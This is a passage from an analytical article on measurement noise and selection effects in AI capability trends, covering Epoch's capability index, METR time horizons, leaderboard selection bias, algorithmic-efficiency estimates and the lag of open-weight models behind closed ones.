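| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 (1 September 2026) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 | 161.71 (1 September) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.48 (1 September) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.06 (1 September) | 162 |
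| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 (23 October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 (23 October) |

The earlier figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The earlier figures for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 come from ProPakistani, a news site that reported Fable 5's record. Lee gave the later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and the earlier figures for Fable 5.1 and Astra. The October scores are from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

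Astra rose 3 points before Epoch announced its Bayesian method in November, so the new method probably didn't cause the rise. Fable 5.1 rose 2 points over the same weeks, which suggests a shared cause, such as new benchmark results. Epoch had been adding benchmarks to the index, including seven around the start of July.

Scores above GPT-5's 150 are especially likely to shift because they are extrapolated from the scale's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If new results shrink the distance between the anchors relative to later gains, the newest models all move up. Increasing each score's distance above 150 by a sixth would take Astra from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166 (own calculation). This fits the pattern of changes, but it may not be exactly what happened, and Gemini 3 Pro's score had earlier moved down.

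Epoch's September reasoning line, extended to 9 November, reaches 167.9. Claude Fable 5.2, released that day, scored 174, about 6 points above the line. If the restatement that raised the scores of Astra and Fable 5.1 also applies to Fable 5.2, it could account for up to 3 of those points, or about 11 weeks of progress on that line. A fair test needs a line fitted to scores as they stood on the date of the new record.

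The Bayesian method made the index sensitive to how the analyst handles perfect scores, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The index's logistic formula never reaches 100%, so a perfect score on a benchmark would imply infinite capability, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. With Epoch's published difficulty and slope for ARC-AGI, treating a perfect score as 99% implies a capability of about 167, and treating it as 99.9% implies about 178 (own calculation). A model's other results reduce the effect, but the strongest models, which set the records, also have the most perfect scores.

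### Noise in the time horizon

Individual records on METR's scale are even less certain. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, which equals 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months (own calculation).

In a note for METR on the time-horizon paper's limitations, one of the paper's main authors wrote that they had no idea whether the true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise because their results are correlated. Even so, the author saw little sense in caring whether a new model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it, although that difference determines whether the model enters a record series.

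The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR runs each model six times on every task, which partly averages out luck in single attempts but not luck in which tasks the suite contains. The original suite had about 170 tasks, and *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, counted only 14 that take humans between one and four hours, the range in which the frontier moved that year.

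Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon depended heavily on a few tasks. The model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. The critic suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because of the danger of misuse, which would mean that a safety decision about one subject lowered the model's general score.

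The critic also points out that the task descriptions are public, so a company could train on similar problems, deliberately or not. Passing one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen the horizon. A commenter on the post gave overall success rates of 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference that corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. Another commenter compared Opus 4.5's success rates at each task length with the earlier trend and judged the model one or two months ahead of it, while its horizon put it four and a half months ahead. By that rough estimate, most of the apparent jump came from the curve fitting.

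Because there are so few long tasks, the results also depend on technical details of the fit. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values when data are scarce. If such a penalty makes the success curve too flat, the estimated horizon is too long for a model that passes most of the tasks, because a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. This kind of error therefore affects the strongest models most.

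METR posted its warning about readings above 16 hours in May 2026, together with the result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It then had no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 was the second-highest-scoring model in Epoch's table at the time, behind its own Pro version, so METR may have been missing a record as well as measuring others poorly. The problem hasn't gone away, even though Kinniment and colleagues added the longer tasks in November, and their paper's title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

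### Does the noise spoil METR's trend?

The critic went further and argued that the straight line on METR's chart is almost automatic. They reproduced the exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy, not which tasks it had passed, and a logistic curve of fixed steepness.

A METR employee replied by fitting a deliberately crude alternative to the logistic curve, and the trend was still exponential. The employee thought the trend arose because the task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores improve at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter dropped the curve and estimated each model's success only from tasks of similar length. The intervals became wider, but the trend looked much the same. The trend therefore doesn't seem to result from the shape of the curve, although the commenters didn't settle how well the task suite represents other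 kinds of work.

The best defence of METR's slope is the wide range it covers. If GPT-2's horizon was 3 seconds, the horizon doubled more than 12 times between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 (own calculation), and an error of a factor of two is only one doubling. The paper's author argues that it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or 3 seconds. Epoch's non-reasoning line is more vulnerable to such errors because it covers only 11.4 points from first record to last, and GPT-4's interval alone is 9.3 points wide.

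This defence works for random errors and for slopes over many years. It is weaker if the estimated lengths of the long tasks are wrong in a consistent direction. A statistician who works with METR estimated that humans had been timed on only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, and had heard that only 60% of the estimated times came within a factor of three of measured ones. If the estimates for long tasks are twice the true lengths, recent models' results are inflated by a doubling that early models' results are not, and progress appears to speed up. METR's own author acknowledges this risk for the acceleration seen in 2025.

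*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis that gives each task its own difficulty, fits four shapes of growth to METR's noisy data, including a straight line on the logarithmic axis and a curve that bends upwards. All four fit the newer data about equally well. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate. It reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, while the upward-bending curve does so in November 2027. The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

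The time-horizon paper's author objected that METR has data back to 2019, which some of these curve shapes would fit badly. The critic then added the older models and still found little difference in fit, although the trend now had a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well. The recent growth rate is therefore fairly well established, but the data aren't enough to determine how it will change.

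### Choosing the best of several private versions

A company can also produce a record by testing several versions of a model before release and publishing only the one with the highest score. The published score is then subject to the winner's curse, even if the public never sees the other versions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score among them would be about 2σ too high on average (own calculation). The actual versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real.

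LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that every company was welcome to submit more models for testing, and that one company's decision to run more tests did not mean the others had been treated unfairly. It also saw no point in showing scores for unreleased models that nobody could use. This reasonably answers the complaint about unequal treatment, but equal access wouldn't remove the bias. If every company tried 27 versions, every published score would be inflated. The remedy is to score the chosen version only on votes cast after the company has chosen it, because the noise in those votes couldn't have affected the choice.

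This leaderboard doesn't feed into Epoch's trend lines, because the index only includes benchmarks scored between 0 and 1 and leaves out ratings based on such contests. The index does use results that companies report about their own models. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may pick the flattering ones, so it also runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards that publish results regardless of the outcome. A new run removes the luck in the company's own test, but a version the company chose because it suited a benchmark will do well on that benchmark again.

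## What happens to the trend when every released model is counted?

In the invented list of models A to F, the line through every release was flatter than the line through the records. Epoch AI's September table shows the opposite over its full length. A least-squares line through all 230 models rises 18.0 points a year, while a line through the 18 models that set an overall record rises 13.6 (own calculations). The gap between the typical release and the best one has been narrowing, but partly because the kinds of model in the table have changed.

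### The average release and the record

Grouping the models by release year shows where the steep slope comes from (own calculations):

| Release year | Models | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 54.3 | 104.4 | 102.8 | 126.2 |
| 2024 | 62 | 87.3 | 122.5 | 120.0 | 142.7 |
| 2025 | 60 | 127.7 | 142.1 | 142.0 | 155.1 |
| 2026, to mid-August | 58 | 142.4 | 152.1 | 151.9 | 162.5 |

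The mean rose by 49 points over the period and the median by 48, so a few extreme scores can't explain the result. The highest score rose by only 36 points, and the lowest by 88. In 2023 the table included both GPT-4 and models that could barely answer questions. By 2026 its weakest model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored about as high as the best model of 2024.

Whether the full population or the record series is steeper depends on the starting date (own calculations, in points per year):

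| Models released from | All releases | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| 12 September 2024 | 16.2 | 14.2 |
| January 2025 | 12.1 | 14.6 |

A straight line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the first and last records, rises 11.2 points a year. The regression gives a higher rate because 13 of its 18 records date from September 2024 or later, when record scores were rising faster.

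Since the start of 2025, the gap between the best models and the average release has grown by about 2.5 points a year. Companies now release many cheap or fast versions alongside their flagships, which lowers the average. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored 143.6, less than a point above o1's score from 17 months earlier. The difference between the two slopes is not firmly established, though, because the slope of 12.1 has a standard error of about 1 point a year even if every model counts as an independent observation (own calculation).

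A line through 230 models depends much less on any single score than the record lines do. The table's lowest score, stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b's 54.3, lies about 45 points below the line, but leaving that model out lowers the slope by about 0.3 points a year (own calculation). Removing GPT-4 changed the slope of the non-reasoning line by 4.4 points a year. The full-population line is instead vulnerable to the arrival or disappearance of a whole group of models.

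### A changing mix of models

An average can rise even if no kind of model improves. Suppose companies release ten models a year, small ones that always score 95 and large ones that always score 115, and the share of small models falls:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, scoring 95 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Large models, scoring 115 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Mean score | 103 | 109 | 113 |
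| Median score | 95 | 115 | 115 |
| Running maximum | 115 | 115 | 115 |

A line through all thirty models rises 5 points a year, although a small model in year 3 is no better than one in year 1. The median also rises, jumping 20 points in the year when large models become the majority and then staying flat. The running maximum correctly shows no progress. An analyst can remove the effect of the changing mix of small and large models by averaging each class separately and combining the averages with the same weights every year, which gives a slope of zero.

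Something similar happened in the September table. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Of the 50 models from 2023, 27 had 15 billion parameters or fewer, and most were open models from companies and research groups that weren't competing with GPT-4. Splitting the first two years by size separates improvement from changes in the mix (own calculations):

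| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion parameters or fewer | 94.3 (27 models) | 108.4 (23 models) | +14.1 |
| All other models | 112.7 (23 models) | 126.8 (39 models) | +14.1 |
| Full population | 102.8 (50 models) | 120.0 (62 models) | +17.2 |

Both groups improved by 14.1 points, but the average for all models rose by 17.2. The other 3.1 points appeared because small models' share of the table fell from 54% to 37%.

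The effect was larger the following year, because the table has no model from 2025 or 2026 that is known to be this small. The average for all models rose 22.0 points from 2024 to 2025, but the rise was 15.2 points when measured against only the larger models of 2024 (own calculation). Removing the 50 small models, all from before 2025, lowers the slope for the whole period from 18.0 to 14.1 points a year (own calculation), close to the 13.6 of the record series.

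The figure of 14.1 points a year may understate how fast larger models have improved. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, and some recent ones counted as larger, such as GPT-5 nano, may well be small. If so, they lower the group's later averages.

Changes in the mix of small and large models explain only part of the catching up. No model beat GPT-4 in 2023, yet the average score of new releases rose from 98.9 in the first half of that year to 106.1 in the second. The share of small models fell only from 57% to 52%, which accounts for about 1 of the 7 points (own calculations). The rest was real improvement by companies trailing OpenAI, which the record series doesn't show.

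Releases also differ in price and purpose, and a specialised model can score low on a general index while being very good at its own job. On 18 September 2024 Alibaba released six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, with scores from 87.3 to 119.2. Those six and INTELLECT-1, a small model from Prime Intellect that scored 100.2, are 7 of the 142 models released since 12 September 2024. Without these seven, all from the first three months, the slope for the whole period falls from 16.2 to 13.0 points a year (own calculation). The record line's slope is 14.2, so leaving them out makes the average release appear to be falling behind the record line instead of catching up.

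Economists have the same problem with price indices. Zhu found that the average list price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Over the same months, a regression comparing prices at equal capability showed a fall of about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). Both figures are correct because the models on sale were becoming more capable. An index that followed each model's own price from month to month fell by only about 7% a year, since most of the improvement arrived with new models. Capability trends could similarly be measured by comparing models at equal size or price, but companies often withhold the necessary information.

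### Who gets into "all models"

No dataset contains every release. Zhu found list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and Epoch's collection of benchmark results had at least one usable score for 782 models. The September table has 230 models. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. A model's chance of being included depends on how capable it is, when it came out and who took an interest in it.

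Part of the selection comes from requiring a minimum number of benchmark scores per model. Ho and colleagues required four scores of any size. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now requires at least four between 0.1 and 0.9, after an adjustment that sets random guessing to zero. Scores nearer to 0 or 1 are weak evidence of capability.

The index's formula shows which models can meet this condition. A model's expected score lies between 0.1 and 0.9 when its capability is within 2.2/slope points of the benchmark's difficulty. WeirdML counts towards the minimum for models with capabilities from about 118 to 173. ARC-AGI has the same difficulty but a steeper slope, so it counts only for models from about 135 to 156 (own calculation). A small model with a capability of 110 would need results on four easier benchmarks.

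Such tests exist, but fewer people may be running them on new models. The index still includes older benchmarks of everyday reasoning, such as HellaSwag and PIQA, and takes their scores from developers' reports. When developers stop reporting an old test, a new small model has one fewer way into the index. Zhu's data fit this explanation. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten older benchmarks that connect the generations of Zhu's scale, compared with 19% on the rest.

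Epoch AI's focus on models that could be at the frontier has a similar effect. Google released Gemma 3 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, but only the largest is in the September table. The disappearance of small models from the table therefore at least partly reflects which models people test, rather than which models companies release.

Selective testing can change an average a lot. If Epoch had scored only the better half of the 2023 models, that year's average would have been 113.5 instead of 102.8 (own calculation). The difference equals about nine months of progress on the reasoning line. A testing rule that gradually became this selective would add the same amount to the trend over several years without any model improving. Stricter selection has little effect on the frontier, because the models it removes wouldn't have set records.

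Datasets built for other purposes are selective too. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* describes a separate database that emphasizes AI models that advanced the state of the art or had a large impact. Ho and colleagues applied its criteria to their own sample and found that a little over half of the models were notable. A model can qualify with more than 5,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, more than a million monthly users or state-of-the-art performance. The last criterion selects models by the quantity a trend is supposed to measure, so an average over notable models is already partly a frontier series.

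METR's list is even further from a full population, and it omits some of the most capable models. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, though it also tests some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Each evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. Open models also need a hosting provider that keeps no data, because some of the tasks are private. METR has measured several open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but an average over its list would still mostly describe models that METR had a reason to worry about.

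### Several entries for one model

Even with a complete list, the number of models depends on what counts as one release. Epoch combines results for models with the same name and release day, but lists later versions separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore appears four times in the September table, with release dates from April to September 2025 and scores between 140.5 and 143.4. Epoch also lists different sizes separately, so Meta's first LLaMA release counts as four models and Qwen2.5-Coder as six.

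These entries aren't independent observations. Versions of one model share training data and methods, and if one lies below the trend line, the others probably do too. For m entries whose deviations from the line have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard formula is

effective number of observations = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between them, six versions from one release carry as much information as 1.2 independent models. An ordinary regression counts them as six, which gives that release too much influence on the slope and makes the standard error too small. Analysts can average each family into a single point, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of individual models. Neither method determines how much weight a family should get, and a line through all releases gives a model with a handful of users the same weight as one with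 millions.

Some selection also happens within each entry. Epoch takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all the settings in which someone tested it, such as different amounts of thinking effort. It does this to capture the upper end of what the model can do, but the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. Recent reasoning models have more settings to choose from than models from 2023, so this may make both the full-population line and the record line slightly too steep.

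### Compute efficiency estimated from all models

The choice of models also affects estimates of how much AI progress comes from better methods and how much from more computation. Ho and colleagues measured the yearly fall in the training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training, that a model needs to reach a given capability. They assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

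Here k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, reaching the same capability takes e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The frontier rose about 0.55 units a year on the paper's own capability scale.

The paper's main method estimates k within families of models that share the same algorithms and data, so that compute is the main difference between members. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Using that k, b rose by 0.297 a year among models on the capability frontier, so the efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The paper also tracked the "frontier of algorithmic quality", the models with the highest b so far, and found a gain of about 9× a year. That series is a running maximum of b, so noise raises it too, and a small, efficient model can set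 a record for b without being among the most capable.

Estimating k from every model with a known training compute lowers both figures:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Capability frontier, gain per year | Algorithmic-quality frontier, gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |
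| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× (1–50) | 9× (3–40) |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) | 3.5× (2.6–4.8) |

The ranges are 95% intervals, except in the average row, where the range is the spread across the three families. Every row gives the yearly gain for frontier models, and only the models used to estimate k differ between rows. The drop from 6× to 2.7× therefore doesn't mean that ordinary models improve more slowly than frontier ones.

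The all-model estimate is lower because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. A line that relates capability to compute alone can't separate the two, and it attributes some of the benefit of better algorithms to compute. For a straight-line fit, the size of the error is

estimated k = true k + Cov(log compute, b) / Var(log compute)

When compute and algorithmic quality rise together, their covariance is positive, which makes the estimate of k too high. Tenfold more compute adds 0.39 units of capability if k is 0.168, and 0.51 if k is 0.22 (own calculation).

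A k that is too high lowers the estimated efficiency gain in two ways. Dividing the same Δb of 0.297 by 0.22 instead of 0.168 reduces the gain from about 5.9× to 3.9×. Compute also accounts for more of the frontier's past progress when k is higher, which leaves less for b. Δb then falls to 0.21, which lowers the gain further, to about 2.6× (own calculations from rounded figures).

Ho and colleagues acknowledge this bias and prefer the family method, although it rests on so few models. Relative to its estimate, the interval of 2.6–4.8× is the narrowest in the algorithmic-quality column apart from the one for the first LLaMA family. But the interval covers only sampling error, so adding data narrows it without reducing the bias.

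Using all models doesn't always give a low figure. When Ho and colleagues fitted capability to compute and release date together, the gain was about 20× a year (7–40×). In this fit, the date term captures whatever improves steadily over time, and the implied k falls to about 0.12 (own calculation). Since compute and date rise together, small changes in the data can shift much of the estimated effect from one to the other. Adding distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, made much less difference, lowering the main estimate from about 6× to 5×.

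Including the date removes the bias only if all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that if companies with better algorithms also train on more data, the regression attributes too much of the improvement to data and understates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let a company lead with less data, the regression overstates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate was 45% a year, but the regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much companies differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

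Whitfill was criticising *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and others that estimated a gain of about 3× a year. The paper put the benefit of extra data at 0.04, while controlled experiments found about 0.37. Taken at face value, the discrepancy means the growth rate was about nine times too high, which would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13× (own calculation). Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the experiments and the observational data could differ for many other reasons.

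Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate that applies to all models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports small training experiments in which some innovations saved more compute the larger the model was. When the paper extrapolates its results to large models, two of these innovations account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, which today's language models use. A transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

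Measured progress then depends on how fast compute grows in the chosen set of models. If the transformer's advantage keeps growing at that rate, models whose compute rises 4.1× a year will appear to gain 1.8× a year in efficiency over LSTMs, even without new inventions. For models whose compute rises 6× a year, the apparent gain is 2.1× a year (own calculations). The paper uses 4.1×, the growth rate for notable models, and mentions that following only the top-performing model at each date would show compute growing faster. But its experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and it extrapolates to 10^23, which is 100,000 times more compute.

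The highest estimates come from following only the most efficient models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, fitted a line for each of several capability levels through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median efficiency gain was 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average was 60×. A similar exercise by Ho and colleagues gave a median of about 10×, with results from 2× to 400×.

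These series are running minimums of compute, so they tend to include models whose compute was underestimated, just as running maximums tend to include models whose scores were high by chance. Short intervals make the problem worse. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that month would imply a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

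Anson Ho, the benchmark paper's lead author, revisited these estimates in the February 2026 Epoch post. Ho called Whitfill's objection potentially devastating, but still thought efficiency improves several-fold each year, because different methods all lead to that conclusion. Ho's best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

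## How far behind are open-weight models, and how does the answer depend on the method?

Since January 2025, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by one to nine months. Some of that range reflects real changes in the gap. The rest comes from which benchmarks analysts choose and how they measure the lag, which is the time between closed models reaching a score and open-weight models matching it.

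### Which weights were public, and when

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. A model needs only open weights to enter the series below.

The data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models show which models have open weights. Classifying models by company would be a mistake because Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of many Qwen models but sells access to Qwen3-Max only through its own service. All of Alibaba's Max models therefore count as closed in the series. If Qwen3.7-Max counted as open, its score of 153.6 in May 2026 would have set an open-weight record, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would not have set one in June.

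A model's listed release date can also be earlier than the date its weights came out, which makes it the wrong date for measuring how far behind open-weight models are. Epoch's September table dates Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to 16 July 2026. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), was still counting down to 27 July, and the weights came out that day, according to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). Such delays are common enough that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category for models with "weights promised, not shipped".

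With that date corrected, 11 open-weight models have set records since DeepSeek-R1, the first open-weight reasoning model in the table (lags are own calculations):

| Open-weight record | Weights public | Score | First-match lag, months | Fitted-line lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 (o1) | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 (o1) | 4.5 |
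| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 (o3) | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 145.0 | 5.5 (o3) | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 (o3) | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 (o3) | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 (GPT-5) | 7.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7.6 |
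| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | 6.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.7 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 5.5 |

A line through the first ten records rises 9.1 points a year. Kimi K3 scored 4.3 points above that line, and adding it raises the slope to 10.4 (own calculations). Both figures are well below the 14.2 points a year of Epoch's reasoning line, so open-weight models seem to be falling behind. If both lines stay straight, the lag grows by

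1 − (open-weight slope / frontier slope)

years per year. That comes to about 4.3 months a year without Kimi K3 and 3.2 months with it.

But the series starts with DeepSeek-R1, at an unusually good moment for open weights. R1 scored 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, released 25 days earlier. If the series starts with V3 instead, its slope is 11.7 points a year, and the lag grows by only about two months a year (own calculations). More than a third of the apparent widening therefore depends on whether the series includes one model from December 2024.

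### Two ways to count the lag

An open-weight model's first-match lag is the time between its release and that of the first model to score at least as high. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 152.0. GPT-5 Pro had scored 150.3, so the first model to reach 152.0 was Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.1. The lag is 210 days, or 6.9 months.

The fitted-line lag uses Epoch's reasoning line in place of actual models:

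fitted-line lag = (height of the line on release day − model's score) / slope of the line

The line reached 152.0 in late September 2025, almost two months before Gemini 3 Pro came out, which makes GLM-5.2's lag 8.6 months.

The methods disagree because the real frontier rises in steps. An open-weight model usually scores between two steps, and the first-match rule pairs it with the higher one, which came out later. This tends to shorten the lag, but the lag can be longer when a closed model is ahead of the trend. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 1.4 points above the trend line in April 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2's lag is longer when measured to o3 than to the line.

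First-match lags are also very sensitive to small differences in score. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 128.97 in July 2024, just above GPT-4o's 128.80, so its match is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its lag is 33 days. If it had scored 0.2 points less, its match would have been GPT-4o and its lag 71 days (own calculation). With the fitted line, a 0.2-point difference changes the lag by only about five days, but one has to trust the line, including its assumption that the frontier advances at a constant rate.

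Someone who has just seen a closed model set a record will probably want to know how long an open-weight model will take to match it. Measuring forward from each closed record gives longer lags than the other methods. Open-weight models took 9.4 months to match o3, 8.0 months to match GPT-5 and 8.2 months to match Gemini 3 Pro. The average for the ten reasoning records that open-weight models had matched by mid-August 2026 is 6.8 months, compared with 5.1 months for the first-match lags in the table and 6.0 months for the fitted-line lags (own calculations). The forward lags are longer because the open-weight record rises in steps, and the model that finally passes a closed record often passes it by some distance. As a forecast, 6.8 months is still somewhat too low, because the average leaves out GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which no open-weight model had yet matched.

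### The same models on a different index

The choice of index matters even more than the counting rule. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the first-match rule to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart, does the same with that company's Intelligence Index. Here are their results next to first-match lags from Epoch's September table, in months:

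| Model | Epoch's index (own calculations) | Artificial Analysis | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 1.1 | 2.3 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 | 9.8 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 4.3 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.9 | 3.4 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Kimi K3 | 4.7 | 3.1 | Raschka |

On Epoch's index, the two 2026 models are further behind than the three older ones, but on the Artificial Analysis indices, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are further behind than either 2026 model. So we can't tell from these data whether open-weight models have been catching up or falling behind since early 2025, and anyone who quotes a trend in the lag should say which index it comes from.

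It isn't obvious which index to prefer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, doubts that any single set of benchmarks works for the whole period and compares open and closed models on tests from their own time. On four such tests, Meta's Llama 2-70B averaged 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, on a scale where the best result of the era is 100. In Epoch's table, Llama 2-70B scores slightly higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 113.6 to 113.0.

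### Why the biases need not cancel

The upward biases of the closed and open-weight running maximums don't simply cancel when we subtract one from the other:

measured gap = true gap + bias of the closed maximum − bias of the open-weight maximum

The two biases would be equal only by chance, because the two sets differ in how many models they contain and how precisely people have measured those models.

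Suppose there are five equally good closed models, whose scores have noise of σ = 2 points, and three equally good open-weight models, whose scores have noise of σ = 1.2 points. On average, the highest closed score is then 2.3 points too high and the highest open-weight score 1.0 points too high, so the measured gap is 1.3 points too wide, or about a month of frontier progress. With two closed models, ten open-weight models and σ = 2 for both groups, the gap is instead about 2 points too narrow (own calculations).

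In Epoch's September table, the 90% intervals for the open-weight records, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, are 3.8 and 5.0 points wide, narrower than Claude Fable 5's 6.4. This is partly because the scale fixes GPT-5 at 150, so scores close to 150 can vary less. Uncertainty about how far to stretch the scale above 150 shifts all the strongest models' scores together, so it makes the gap uncertain but doesn't change which model holds the record.

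Tuning to public benchmarks is probably a bigger problem than noise, because taking more measurements doesn't remove it. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly 4–6 months on nine public benchmarks but 8–10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones.

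Four months corresponds to almost 5 points on Epoch's reasoning line, more than either bias in the examples above. But I wouldn't add four months to every published lag, because the private benchmarks may also be harder or cover different subjects, and 17 benchmarks are too few to separate these explanations. The direction of the adjustment seems more certain. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even on those.

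The published lags compare open-weight models with the best closed models on sale. AI companies sometimes keep their strongest systems unreleased, which also makes the true gap wider than the measured one.

### Current estimates

Epoch AI's latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that open-weight models lag by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch found the open-weight model with the highest score so far, then looked for the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better than that model. The four-month figure is the average lag over all those days.

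The "not significantly better" rule is lenient. Epoch generated many alternative sets of scores by resampling the benchmark results, and an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of them. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. The two extra months correspond to about 2.4 points on the reasoning line, which is roughly how far behind a model can be and still count as caught up under the lenient rule. Less precise measurement also shortens the lag under that rule, because it makes it harder to show that the closed model is better.

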